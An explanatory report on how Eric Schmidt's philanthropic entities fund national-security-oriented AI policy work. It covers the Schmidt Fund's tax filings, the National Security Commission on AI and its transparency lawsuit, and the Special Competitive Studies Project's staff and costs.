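# Eric Schmidt's philanthropy and the national-security strand of AI policy funding

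## Who is Eric Schmidt, and which organisations carry his AI money?

Eric Schmidt is an American technologist and former chief executive of Google. He and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, fund scientific research, scholarships and work on AI policy. Some private donors to AI policy, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly want to prevent mass harm from AI that people misuse or fail to control. Schmidt's policy money belongs to a national-security strand, whose main aim is to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. The money goes through several organisations with similar names but very different legal duties, and how much outsiders can learn about a payment depends on which organisation made it.

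Schmidt worked at Sun Microsystems and Novell before joining Google, where he was chief executive from 2001 to 2011, executive chairman until 2018 and technical adviser until 2020, according to Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022). From 2016 to 2020 he led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology, according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), a biography for a congressional hearing. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission. In October 2021 he founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue the commission's work. He is also chair and chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space (Milken Institute, *Eric Schmidt*). On October 31, 2026 he became chair of the California Institute of Technology's trustees (Caltech,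 *Dr. Eric Schmidt Elected as Chair of the Board of Trustees*, 2026).

Schmidt most likely still chairs SCSP, though sources conflict slightly. SCSP's staff page listed him as chair in December 2025, with Ylli Bajraktari as chief executive, and the Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Eric Schmidt*, still gave him the title in July 2026. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 called him the former chair in June 2026, in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report on a talk he had given at an SCSP event the month before. The Aspen biography may be out of date, but a passing phrase in a news item is weak evidence that he has stepped down.

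### A company, a foundation and the foundation's subsidiaries

The best-known name is Schmidt Futures, which the couple founded in 2017 and which calls itself a philanthropic initiative. It is not a legal entity in its own right. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, describes it as an initiative of Futures Action Network LLC, a private for-profit company belonging to Eric Schmidt. An LLC, or limited liability company, is the usual form of a small American business. A growing number of rich donors give through one because a single company can make grants, hire staff, buy shares in start-ups, lobby Congress and support political causes. They give up the tax deduction that a gift to charity would earn, but the company does not have to disclose publicly whom it pays.

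In April 2022 Eric Braverman was chief executive of Schmidt Futures and Tom Kalil was its chief innovation officer. Several programmes on its fact sheet at the time related to AI and national strength. The Plaintext Group wrote for policymakers about AI research, semiconductors and modernising government, with the stated aim of strengthening US leadership. The International Strategy Forum brought together young people working in geopolitics and technology. AI2050 was to spend $125 million over five years on researchers trying to make AI good for society. Most of the fact sheet, though, covered other work: a scholarship scheme for teenagers called Rise, rural and tribal broadband, climate models and resettling Afghan refugees.

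The organisation behind the brand is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, or the Schmidt Fund. It is a private foundation, meaning a charity financed by one or a few donors. The donors get a tax deduction, and in return the foundation has legal duties. Every year it must file a public tax return, Form 990-PF, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and names the foundation's officers, best-paid staff and largest contractors. It must also spend roughly 5 percent of its investment assets on charitable work each year. In 2021 the Schmidt Fund's qualifying spending was $62.5 million, just above the required $61.2 million. It could also have counted a $60.8 million surplus from 2019 and 2020 toward the requirement.

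A private foundation may not take part in elections and may do almost no lobbying. The lobbying restriction concerns legislation, so a foundation cannot urge members of Congress to vote for a particular bill, but it can advise a federal agency on how to run a programme. It can also publish non-partisan analysis, and its people can testify at a congressional committee's written request.

SCSP began inside this foundation. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project (Oct 5, 2021)* (2021) introduced the think tank as a new initiative. The Schmidt Fund's tax return for that year listed SCSP among the Fund's direct activities and Bajraktari among the Fund's officers. The Fund paid SCSP's staff and bills directly, so its most prominent policy project was not a grantee and does not appear on its grant list. The lobbying restriction also applies to SCSP. Its senior directors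 of government affairs may brief congressional offices on its analysis, but they may not press for or against a bill.

Schmidt Sciences, the youngest of the group, dates from 2024 and funds research in AI and computing, astrophysics, biology, climate and the workings of science. Like Futures Action Network, it is an LLC, but it counts as part of a charity because the Schmidt Fund owns it, and tax law treats an LLC with a single charitable owner as part of that charity. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* describe it as a non-profit and a subsidiary of the Fund, and give the Fund's taxpayer number. The Fund reports Schmidt Sciences' spending on its own tax return.

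| Organisation | Legal form | Lobbying | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Futures | Brand of Futures Action Network LLC, a for-profit company | Allowed | Whatever it or its recipients choose to publish |
| The Schmidt Fund | Private foundation | Almost none | Every grant, top salaries, largest contractors |
| SCSP | Began as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund | Almost none | Costs and senior pay, within the Fund's return |
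| Schmidt Sciences | Non-profit LLC that the Schmidt Fund owns | Almost none | Grants and senior pay, within the Fund's return |

The couple's other organisations have little to do with AI policy. Wendy Schmidt leads one of them, the Schmidt Family Foundation, which works on energy, food and the oceans.

### Following the money through 2021

The 2021 return of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation is the most useful single document on how these organisations are connected, because it covers the year when SCSP began and Schmidt Futures was operating at full capacity. The Fund's *Form 990-PF* (2022), filed in November 2022, reports that it received $359.5 million in contributions and about $53 million from investments. It lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the managers who had contributed substantially to the Fund. At the end of the year, the Fund held $1.72 billion, three quarters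 of it in company shares.

The Fund granted about $36 million in 2021. The Schmidts put in ten times that amount, so the year mainly went to building an endowment. The Fund also ran its own programmes, spending $10.4 million on Rise, $2.0 million on SCSP, $1.3 million on the International Strategy Forum and $1.0 million on Convergent Research, an incubator for scientific projects.

The largest payment to any contractor, $11.0 million, went to Futures Action Network. The Fund listed the company at its own address, a suite in Palo Alto, and described the service as "grant advisor". The payment equals 31 cents for every dollar of grants paid, a high price if the company only recommended recipients, but it probably did a good deal more. ProPublica's page of the foundation's filings, *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, shows that in 2018 the Fund had Kalil on its own payroll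 at $283,250, along with two less senior managers. All three are missing from the 2019 list, yet Kalil and one of the managers, Cassandra Crockett, were still working for Schmidt Futures in 2022. Most likely, the staff moved to the company and the Fund began paying the company for their time. If so, much of the $11.0 million was the wage bill of Schmidt Futures, and salaries that had been public were no longer disclosed.

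Such an arrangement is legal within limits. Tax law forbids most dealings between a foundation and its insiders, including large donors, managers and the companies they control, but it lets the foundation pay insiders a reasonable price for professional services. The Fund reported that it had paid insiders in 2021 and that every payment fell within the law's exceptions, but it did not have to explain how it had judged whether the prices were reasonable.

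Most of the grants are a long way from AI policy. The biggest was $5 million for an emergency fund for schools. The Rhodes Trust in Oxford, which runs Rise and a science fellowship with the Schmidts, received $8.4 million in three parts, and France's national research centre got $2.7 million to model sea ice. A smaller group of grants does concern technology, security or China:

- $3 million to the New Venture Fund, a charity that houses other people's projects, for America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund for technologies that its backers consider strategic;
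- $1 million to Harvard for fellows in its Technology and Public Purpose project;
- $106,470 to Rethink Charity for a "TikTok observatory";
- $50,000 to Young Professionals in Foreign Policy for a programme on US–China futures;
- $10,000 to the think tank New America for a cybersecurity fellowship.

These add up to about $4.2 million. Adding the cost of SCSP and the International Strategy Forum brings the total to $7.5 million, an eighth of the $60.2 million the Fund spent on charitable purposes that year. This total is generous, since America's Frontier Fund and the Harvard project covered technology in general and not only AI. But it leaves out any policy work Futures Action Network did for its fee, which could be substantial, since the Plaintext Group was a Schmidt Futures programme.

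Two more entries show the Fund helping the federal government directly. It gave the Department of Education $500,000 for a learning software prize and paid Luminary Labs, a consulting firm, $50,000 to support a federal competition for regional economic development. Neither concerned AI policy, but both show that the Schmidts' partnership with government was open and ordinary in other fields.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit, ran the Day One Project, which started in January 2020 and placed fellows in federal agencies. InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists* lists Schmidt Futures as one of the project's more than twenty funders. FAS does not appear on the grant list in the Fund's 2021 return, which rules out only a grant from the Fund in that year. The support may have come from the company, from another Schmidt entity, or from the Fund in a different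 year.

The Fund also answered yes-or-no questions about its conduct, denying that it had tried to influence legislation or agreed to pay money or property to any government official. Both answers cover the foundation and its subsidiaries, but not Futures Action Network or a non-profit that takes Schmidt money and then pays someone's salary.

### Growth since 2020

The Fund's spending has since grown about sixfold. The table gives its main figures in millions of dollars, from tax returns collected by ProPublica. "Charitable disbursements" include grants, the Fund's own programmes and the cost of administering both.

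| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 448.1 |
| 2019 | 106.9 | 68.6 | 585.8 |
| 2020 | 335.3 | 50.1 | 1,055.7 |
| 2021 | 359.5 | 60.2 | 1,715.6 |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 160.4 | 1,117.7 |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 254.7 | 1,403.0 |
| 2024 | 255.3 | 315.9 | 1,589.5 |

Over the seven years, the Fund took in $1.34 billion in contributions and spent $940 million. Spending in excess of income explains only $60 million of the drop in assets in 2022. A fall in the value of the Fund's shares presumably explains most of the rest.

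The share of disbursements that goes to grants varies. Granted AI, a commercial database for grant-seekers, puts grants at $37 million in 2020 and $244.1 million in 2024. GrantExec's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists 131 grants totalling $81.7 million. GrantExec dates them to 2023, but the total assets it gives match the 2022 return, which would make the grants about half of 2022 disbursements. The two largest recipients it lists were the Rhodes Trust, with $12.5 million for Rise, and Convergent Research.

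Most of the Fund's money goes to science and education, so the rise from $50 million to $316 million should not be read as a rise in spending on AI policy. Kindora's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, another database entry, describes the typical recipients as researchers, fellowship holders, universities and research centres. The Fund's payroll has also shifted towards science. In 2022 its five best-paid people all worked for SCSP, but in 2024 the best-paid was Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, at $683,667. SCSP had also grown, but it was one part of a much larger foundation.

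### What the returns cannot show

Public records don't show how much Schmidt spends on AI policy in total. Futures Action Network files no public list of grants. If the company gave money to a think tank in 2021, whether from its fee from the Fund or from Schmidt's own money, the payment would be public only if the think tank disclosed it. The same is true of anything Schmidt gave personally. The Fund's totals are therefore a minimum for the couple's giving, and outsiders can't tell how far the true figure exceeds them.

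The form also gives less detail than it appears to. A foundation describes only its four largest direct activities, so a small policy team could cost several hundred thousand dollars a year without being mentioned. It names only its five largest contractors, so in 2021 the Schmidt Fund did not have to identify 41 others that each earned over $50,000. Grants that pass through an intermediary can also be hard to trace. The $3 million for America's Frontier Fund went to the New Venture Fund, and only the wording in the "purpose" column shows where the money was going.

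The returns also come out late. The Schmidt Fund filed its 2021 return in November 2022, after press coverage of the controversy over its founder's ties to the White House science office had ended. ProPublica's newest figures are for 2024.

Claims that Schmidt's policy spending is large or small therefore rest on partial figures. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, since many donors use companies for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as investing and giving through the same team.

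### The reorganisation since 2023

Between 2022 and 2024 the people and programmes of Schmidt Futures dispersed. Convergent Research seems to have been the first to leave. It had been a subsidiary, and became independent in 2022 when the Fund gave it $8.2 million in cash and ownership of its LLC, which the Fund valued at about $965,000. Convergent's two chief officers left the Fund's payroll after that year.

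Braverman was the next to leave, in August 2023, according to the Fund's return for that year. He had received between $554,000 and $581,000 a year as a director of the Fund from 2019 to 2021, and nothing in 2022, when he was presumably paid from elsewhere.

In 2024 the Schmidts set up Schmidt Sciences to bring their scientific programmes together. Feldman, who had been chief scientist at Schmidt Futures, became its president, and AI2050 moved with him. The programme's home page is now Schmidt Sciences' *AI2050*. The move considerably increased disclosure, because research money that a company's staff once helped to direct now comes from a subsidiary of the foundation, whose grants and senior salaries are public.

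According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Kalil left to found Renaissance Philanthropy, also in 2024. He had been the most senior person at Schmidt Futures with a background in federal science policy, so the organisation lost much of its connection to Washington's science officials when he left.

SCSP is still part of Schmidt's network of organisations, though its exact place there has become less clear. The Fund stopped paying Bajraktari as the think tank's chief executive in May 2023. In 2024 it listed him again under that title, without pay, while it paid SCSP's executive vice-president, Michael Gable, $418,971. In May 2026, *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, an entry in Deep Tech Week's events directory, described SCSP as a subsidiary of an "Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation" that receives its money through the Fund. An operating foundation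 is a private foundation that runs its own programmes instead of mainly making grants, which would suit a think tank. This arrangement would also explain why the Fund stopped paying Bajraktari, but a single directory entry is weak evidence for it.

Outsiders can identify little that remains of Schmidt Futures. Its best-known executives have left, its science work has a new name, and recent biographies of Schmidt either omit it or mention it only as something he co-founded in 2017. Some of its talent programmes may continue under the old brand. Futures Action Network could equally have closed or be doing other work, and because it is a private company, no public tax return would show which.

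## What did the national AI commission do under Schmidt?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its annual Pentagon policy bill, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018. Two House members, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik, took credit for leading the effort, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Congress asked the commission to work out how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence, covering subjects that included competitiveness, research funding, training, ethics and the risks of military use.

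The commission had 15 members. The secretaries of defence and commerce and the leading Democrats and Republicans on six congressional committees each chose at least one. Under the act, the members elected their chair, and they picked Schmidt, who already chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, became vice-chair.

Four of the other commissioners worked for companies that sell computing to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities, investment firms and government. One was Jason Matheny, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) objected that the companies stood to profit from the commission's advice. Schmidt also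 held investments in AI companies while he was chair.

The commission could only advise. Judge Trevor McFadden found in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) that its duties were to conduct a review and report to the president and Congress. It could not make binding decisions, and he saw no sign that it could compel testimony. But it had good access. Ylli Bajraktari, its executive director, wrote in NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal departments had lent it civilian and military staff and that congressional aides had worked closely with it.

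### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commission worked in private for more than a year. Between March 2019 and January 2020, the full commission met five times without advance notice or public access. Its working groups met many more times, and the commission received more than 100 briefings. These figures come from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy and open government. EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself that September. On September 27, 2019, it sued the Pentagon, the commission, and Schmidt as the commission's chair.

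The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers without being asked.

The government first argued that the commission was not an agency, so the Freedom of Information Act did not apply. McFadden rejected this in December 2019 in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and the commission began releasing records the next month. The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, as the court had ruled, it could not also be an advisory committee, and its meetings could stay closed. Its lawyers added that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, and the law on advisory committees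 exempts groups made up entirely of such people.

McFadden rejected both arguments on June 1, 2020. He relied mainly on the text of the 2019 act, in which Congress had also set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body for cyber security, and expressly exempted it from both transparency laws. Congress had not exempted the AI commission, and he took the difference to be deliberate. He also reasoned that the commissioners could not be permanent employees of an organisation that Congress had called temporary.

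EPIC won only part of its case. McFadden had earlier refused to order the commission to release its records faster, and he dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because the commission had too little power to count as an agency under that law's narrower definition. But he ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. The two sides settled in July 2021. EPIC (2021) said the settlement covered its legal fees, and Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) confirmed that the court had dismissed the case.

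The commission publicly defended itself as having been open. It listed five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*. There is no reason to doubt these figures, and EPIC also refers to thousands of pages. But the commission wrote that it had held the sessions "as a Federal Advisory Committee" without mentioning that the government had gone to court to deny that it was one.

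The order came after the commission had settled its first recommendations behind closed doors. It published them in March 2020, according to *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020). Later proposals were heard in public but met little resistance. When the commissioners voted on an interim report that autumn, they adopted almost all of the 80 recommendations before them, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*.

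The released papers also include some of the commissioners' briefing material. One document described the consequences of Chinese surveillance as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI. A presentation from outside the commission recommended AI tools for screening job applicants. These briefings were not the commission's conclusions, and its final report treated Chinese surveillance as a threat to democratic values.

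### The final report

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report in an online public session on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has 756 pages, including sixteen chapters of argument and "blueprints for action" with instructions for each department. The commission also drafted bills and executive orders for sympathetic members of Congress and officials to work from.

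The commission's argument centred on China. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance*, the commission presented China as the first country since the Second World War to threaten American technological dominance and the economic and military power that depends on it. It considered China already a peer in AI, and The Washington Times (2021) quoted its conclusion that "we must win the AI competition".

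As part of its case, NSCAI said in *Chapter 14* that Chinese technology theft costs the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. Its source was a newspaper article quoting a US counterintelligence official, which is weak evidence for such a large figure. But the commission did not want to cut most research ties with China. It noted that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese students who earn doctorates at American universities stay in the country. It wanted to attract more of them, with stricter vetting for applicants with ties to military or intelligence institutions.

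The commission's best-known proposal was to spend $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, partly by building computing facilities that researchers outside the big companies could use. The commission called this sum a "modest down payment" and expected federal AI spending to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Winters put the Biden administration's request for civilian AI research in 2022 at $1.7 billion. Even spread over five years, $40 billion would have been nearly five times that amount annually.

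The commission also thought the government had too few people who could buy, build or use AI. It proposed a digital service academy, whose students would commit to several years of government work in return for a free degree, and a civilian reserve of technologists who would work for agencies part-time. Congress had created neither by the time the commission closed. The commission said that by 2025 the Pentagon should have the foundations in place for using AI widely. It added that even well-equipped American forces would be at a disadvantage without new ways of fighting. It expected intelligence agencies to gain more than any other part of national security from adopting AI quickly.

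The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chipmaking and to make more of its advanced chips at home, with a tax credit for companies that invested in production. It also recommended export controls on the chipmaking machines China would need to catch up, and proposed a new White House body to oversee the whole technology strategy.

### Safety, testing and autonomous weapons

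The commission treated safety mainly as reliability, meaning whether a system would work as its operators expected. The online edition of NSCAI's *The Final Report* calls this "justified confidence" and divides the advice into robust systems, human-machine cooperation, testing, leadership, and accountability. The commission asked each department and military service with a security role to appoint a senior official for responsible AI.

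The commission would not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. It thought they could bring military and even humanitarian benefits, and wanted the United States to reduce the dangers through talks with allies and rivals. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), from The Batch, a newsletter for AI practitioners, summarised the commission's position as support for fully autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorised their use and kept to international law. The newsletter opposed such weapons and reported critics' fears of an arms race. The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons. It wanted Washington to state publicly that only a human could order their use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

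To protect civil liberties, the commission also recommended risk assessments for government AI systems, independent audits, a stronger role for the federal privacy board and a task force to suggest legal restrictions. EPIC listed these proposals but still judged the report a failure, because the commission had not asked Congress to ban any particular use of AI. Winters went further and wrote that the commission had made no specific recommendations to Congress for protecting individuals, which is hard to reconcile with EPIC's own list. The narrower complaint about bans is fairer, because the commission proposed procedures for reviewing AI but left legal limits to the proposed task force.

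### Counting the laws

Sources usually say that Congress adopted 19 of the commission's recommendations. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported the commission's statement that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 included "over 19" of them. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that the number was 19. Both figures come from the commission or its former staff, since Rigler had been its director of strategy and communications, according to NSCAI's *Staff List*. The measures included testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, funding AI research outside defence and training personnel officers to recruit AI specialists.

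That act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report, so the 19 came from the commission's earlier memoranda and interim reports. Langevin and Stefanik confirmed that they had worked to include some of the commission's proposals in the act. Their confirmation is better evidence than the commission's own tally, although they had helped to found the commission and had an interest in its success.

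The Batch, citing a *Wired* article, also reported that the commission's recommendations had gone into more than 190 laws in 2021. This can't be right as stated, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. In September 2021 the commission said only that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of which had become law. The 190 figure most likely counted bills or separate provisions.

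After its final report, the commission turned to the next defence act. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that it had about six months to promote its recommendations and see the easier ones carried out. Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners testified at a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. The act passed in December 2021, two months after the commission closed and Bajraktari moved with other staff to SCSP. In the *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary*, the Senate Armed Services Committee said the act implemented "a number of" the commission's recommendations, without saying how many.

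Section 247 of the 2022 act clearly stems from the commission's work, because it names the commission. It requires the secretary of defence to report to Congress every year on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. For each recommendation, the secretary must say whether the department intends to carry it out and, if so, when and with what extra money or legal authority, as SparkGov's *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act* explains. This requirement gave the commission real influence over the Pentagon, though the secretary could still reject its recommendations.

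Some of the credit the commission's staff claimed looks doubtful. Rigler said the State Department had set up a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress about its plan for that bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission's first report.

Inclusion in a defence act does not mean that a proposal has been carried out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, publishes a yearly score for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created alongside Schmidt's. Its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* put the share of that commission's original 82 recommendations that the government had fully implemented at about 35 percent, down from 48 percent a year earlier. Officials can undo reforms or let them lapse. The AI commission's figure of 19 is a count of what its staff thought had entered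 one act, and it does not measure how much of that survived.

### Export controls, from proposal to rule

In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), NSCAI dismissed export controls on AI algorithms as probably useless, since anyone could already obtain the algorithms. It considered controls on hardware more promising. China accounted for 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest or most advanced makers of that equipment were Chinese.

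The main targets were lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Argon fluoride immersion machines are older, but the commission noted that they could still make chips of the 16-nanometre generation and below. It proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, where the leading manufacturers are, normally refuse licences to export either type to China. It also wanted to restrict specialised parts for EUV machines, such as mirrors and light sources.

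The commission was much more cautious about chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could do American competitiveness more harm than good. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that the government stop their use in mass surveillance and make companies report sales to China.

Part of this was already policy. Chinese companies had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 because the Dutch government, under pressure from the Trump administration, had held back a licence (Wilse-Samson, *Chapter 4*). Then, on October 7, 2022, the Biden administration banned sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. It also restricted Americans from helping China develop chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) describes these rules as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy. The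 restrictions on AI chips went far beyond what the commission had asked for. The equipment ban came before any agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

Immersion machines remain the weak point. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called for wider restrictions because China could still buy much of the equipment it needed. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes 5-nanometre chips by using immersion machines in repeated passes. The chips cost an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent from Taiwan's TSMC, and as few as a fifth of them work, but Chinese companies have been willing to pay. Five years after the commission's report, governments had carried out only part of this proposal.

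A simple tally would probably still count the recommendation as adopted, but that would be weak evidence of the commission's influence. The commission cannot have caused the block on EUV sales, which began two years before its report, and the ban on AI chips went against the spirit of its advice. The allied restrictions on immersion machines are more likely to reflect its influence, because it had proposed them in detail two years earlier.

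Even on export controls, others were also pushing for tighter rules. In 2018 Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed controls. By March 2021 the department had not named one, and members of both parties were complaining. Researchers at CSET were also studying chipmaking equipment. Matheny, who had led CSET while he sat on the commission, joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. If officials there took up the idea, they could have got it from the commission, CSET or Matheny, and the commission itself may have got it from CSET.

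Agencies had lent the commission staff and congressional aides had worked with it throughout, so some of its recommendations may have begun with the same officials who later adopted them. The commission could still have helped by drafting text for those ideas and giving them bipartisan backing. Correspondence between its staff and the Commerce Department would be much better evidence of this than the resemblance between a proposal and a later rule.

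Industry lobbying is an even more obvious rival explanation for federal support of chip production. Members of Congress put a tax credit for chip factories into a bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission recommended one in its final report. Congress authorised grants for chipmakers in the fiscal 2021 defence act, and in August 2022 it provided about $52 billion and a tax credit. The industry campaigned for government support throughout. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, represented companies with 98 percent of the American industry's revenue, according to SIA (2021). Those companies stood to receive the money and would have lobbied for it without the commission.

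## What is the Special Competitive Studies Project?

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, on October 5, 2021, four days after the national AI commission closed. SCSP kept the commission's executive director and much of its staff, but Schmidt's money replaced the public funding. SCSP also widened the commission's scope to include energy, robotics, quantum computing and electric cars.

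In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said federal science agencies had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science. He said his years on the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission had convinced him that the country needed to organise and compete differently. The government could not be passive, he added, "but it needs help".

SCSP's model was the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. They gathered prominent thinkers to study the country's problems during the Cold War. SCSP credits the project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' presidential campaigns in 1960. This is a generous assessment from an admirer, but it shows that Schmidt was trying to build a privately funded programme that either party could adopt.

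Kissinger, who had already written a book about AI with Schmidt, endorsed the new project in the launch statement. He had no formal role, but he spoke at SCSP's second board meeting in February 2022, according to *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that is highly critical of Schmidt.

Schmidt recruited Michèle Flournoy, who ran Pentagon policy under Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to lead the project with him. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, also joined. The board includes Democrats and Republicans, but all four members come from defence and security.

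This board, which SCSP now calls a board of advisors, probably doesn't control the organization. Tech Transparency Project found in 2022 that Eric and Wendy Schmidt sat on a separate board of managers. "Managers" is the usual term for the people who run an LLC. If SCSP uses the term that way, the Schmidts have formal authority over the think tank as well as funding it.

### The commission's staff, five years on

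In 2022, Tech Transparency Project counted at least 14 people who had moved from the commission to SCSP, including Ylli Bajraktari, who became chief executive. In August 2026, SCSP's *Who We Are* listed 44 staff besides Bajraktari, 12 of whom had worked for the commission.

The 12 who came from the commission include four of the six people with the rank of vice-president or above, among them Michael Gable, the chief operating officer, and Angela Ponmakha, the chief of staff. SCSP's legal director, Michael Lueptow, had been the commission's general counsel.

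Four of the 44 had worked for the CIA. Chip Usher, the longest-serving, spent 32 years there and now directs SCSP's intelligence work. Another, Ryan Carpenter, came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and had also worked for the commission. Only one biography mentions Schmidt's other organisations. It belongs to David Goodstone, a director for foreign policy, who ran executive communications and special projects at Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences. SCSP has therefore recruited mainly from government and hardly at all from the rest of Schmidt's network.

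SCSP also names more than 80 current and former expert advisers. Five served on the AI commission: Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore. Another, Jim Langevin, helped create the commission when he was in Congress. The list also includes Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under Biden, and the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Ben Horowitz. It doesn't show how much work any of them did, and some may only have attended a meeting or commented on a draft.

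Because SCSP is a private organization, not a federal body, it is not covered by the open-records and open-meetings laws that a court had applied to the commission. Ponmakha's job at the commission had included ensuring that it complied with the open-meetings law. At SCSP, the same people can prepare recommendations on the same subjects in private.

### What SCSP costs

The Schmidt Fund's spending on SCSP rose from $2.0 million in 2021, when the think tank was open for only three months, to $13.4 million in 2022. The 2022 figure comes from an undated summary by Granted AI, but its figures for officers' pay match the Fund's 2022 return. Intellispect, another database of non-profit filings, has the same description of SCSP in its extract from that return.

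SCSP was the Fund's second-largest programme in the 2022 summary, after the Rise scholarships. Its cost was nearly twice the $7.5 million the Fund had spent on all its technology, security and China work in 2021.

Much of the increase probably went on staff and events. Across the whole Fund, wages for employees below officer level rose from $1.3 million in 2021 to $8.7 million in 2022, and spending on travel, conferences and meetings rose from $184,000 to $8.6 million. The Fund's other programmes, especially Rise, account for part of both increases.

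The returns also show what SCSP's senior staff earned. The figures below come from ProPublica and exclude benefits.

| Executive | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ylli Bajraktari, chief executive | $176,125 | $579,500 | $341,718 | $0 |
| Michael Gable, chief operating officer | $160,966 | $407,000 | $463,500 | $418,971 |
| Angela Ponmakha, chief of staff | $82,197 | $362,700 | $411,500 | $371,658 |
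| Tara Rigler, communications | $66,250 | $304,750 | $342,525 | Not listed |

The Fund stopped paying Bajraktari in May 2023. It paid him about $100,000 more that year than he would have earned in five months at his 2022 rate, possibly because of a raise, a bonus or a final payment. He stayed at SCSP, so another organisation presumably began to pay him.

Deep Tech Week says SCSP's parent is an operating foundation, but it is unclear which one. In 2022 Tech Transparency Project could not find SCSP in the public databases of the tax authorities or the state of Virginia, although SCSP described itself as a private foundation. Its absence made sense at the time, since a subsidiary within the Fund needed no return of its own. But if the operating foundation is a separate charity, it must file its own Form 990-PF, which would show some of SCSP's costs.

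SCSP's finances since May 2023 are therefore uncertain. The Fund was still paying Gable and Ponmakha in 2024, so at least part of the payroll had not moved. The budget has probably not shrunk, because SCSP had about 30 full-time staff in late 2023 and listed 44 in 2026. The $13.4 million figure is for 2022 and may be well below what SCSP costs today.

### How it can advise Congress without lobbying

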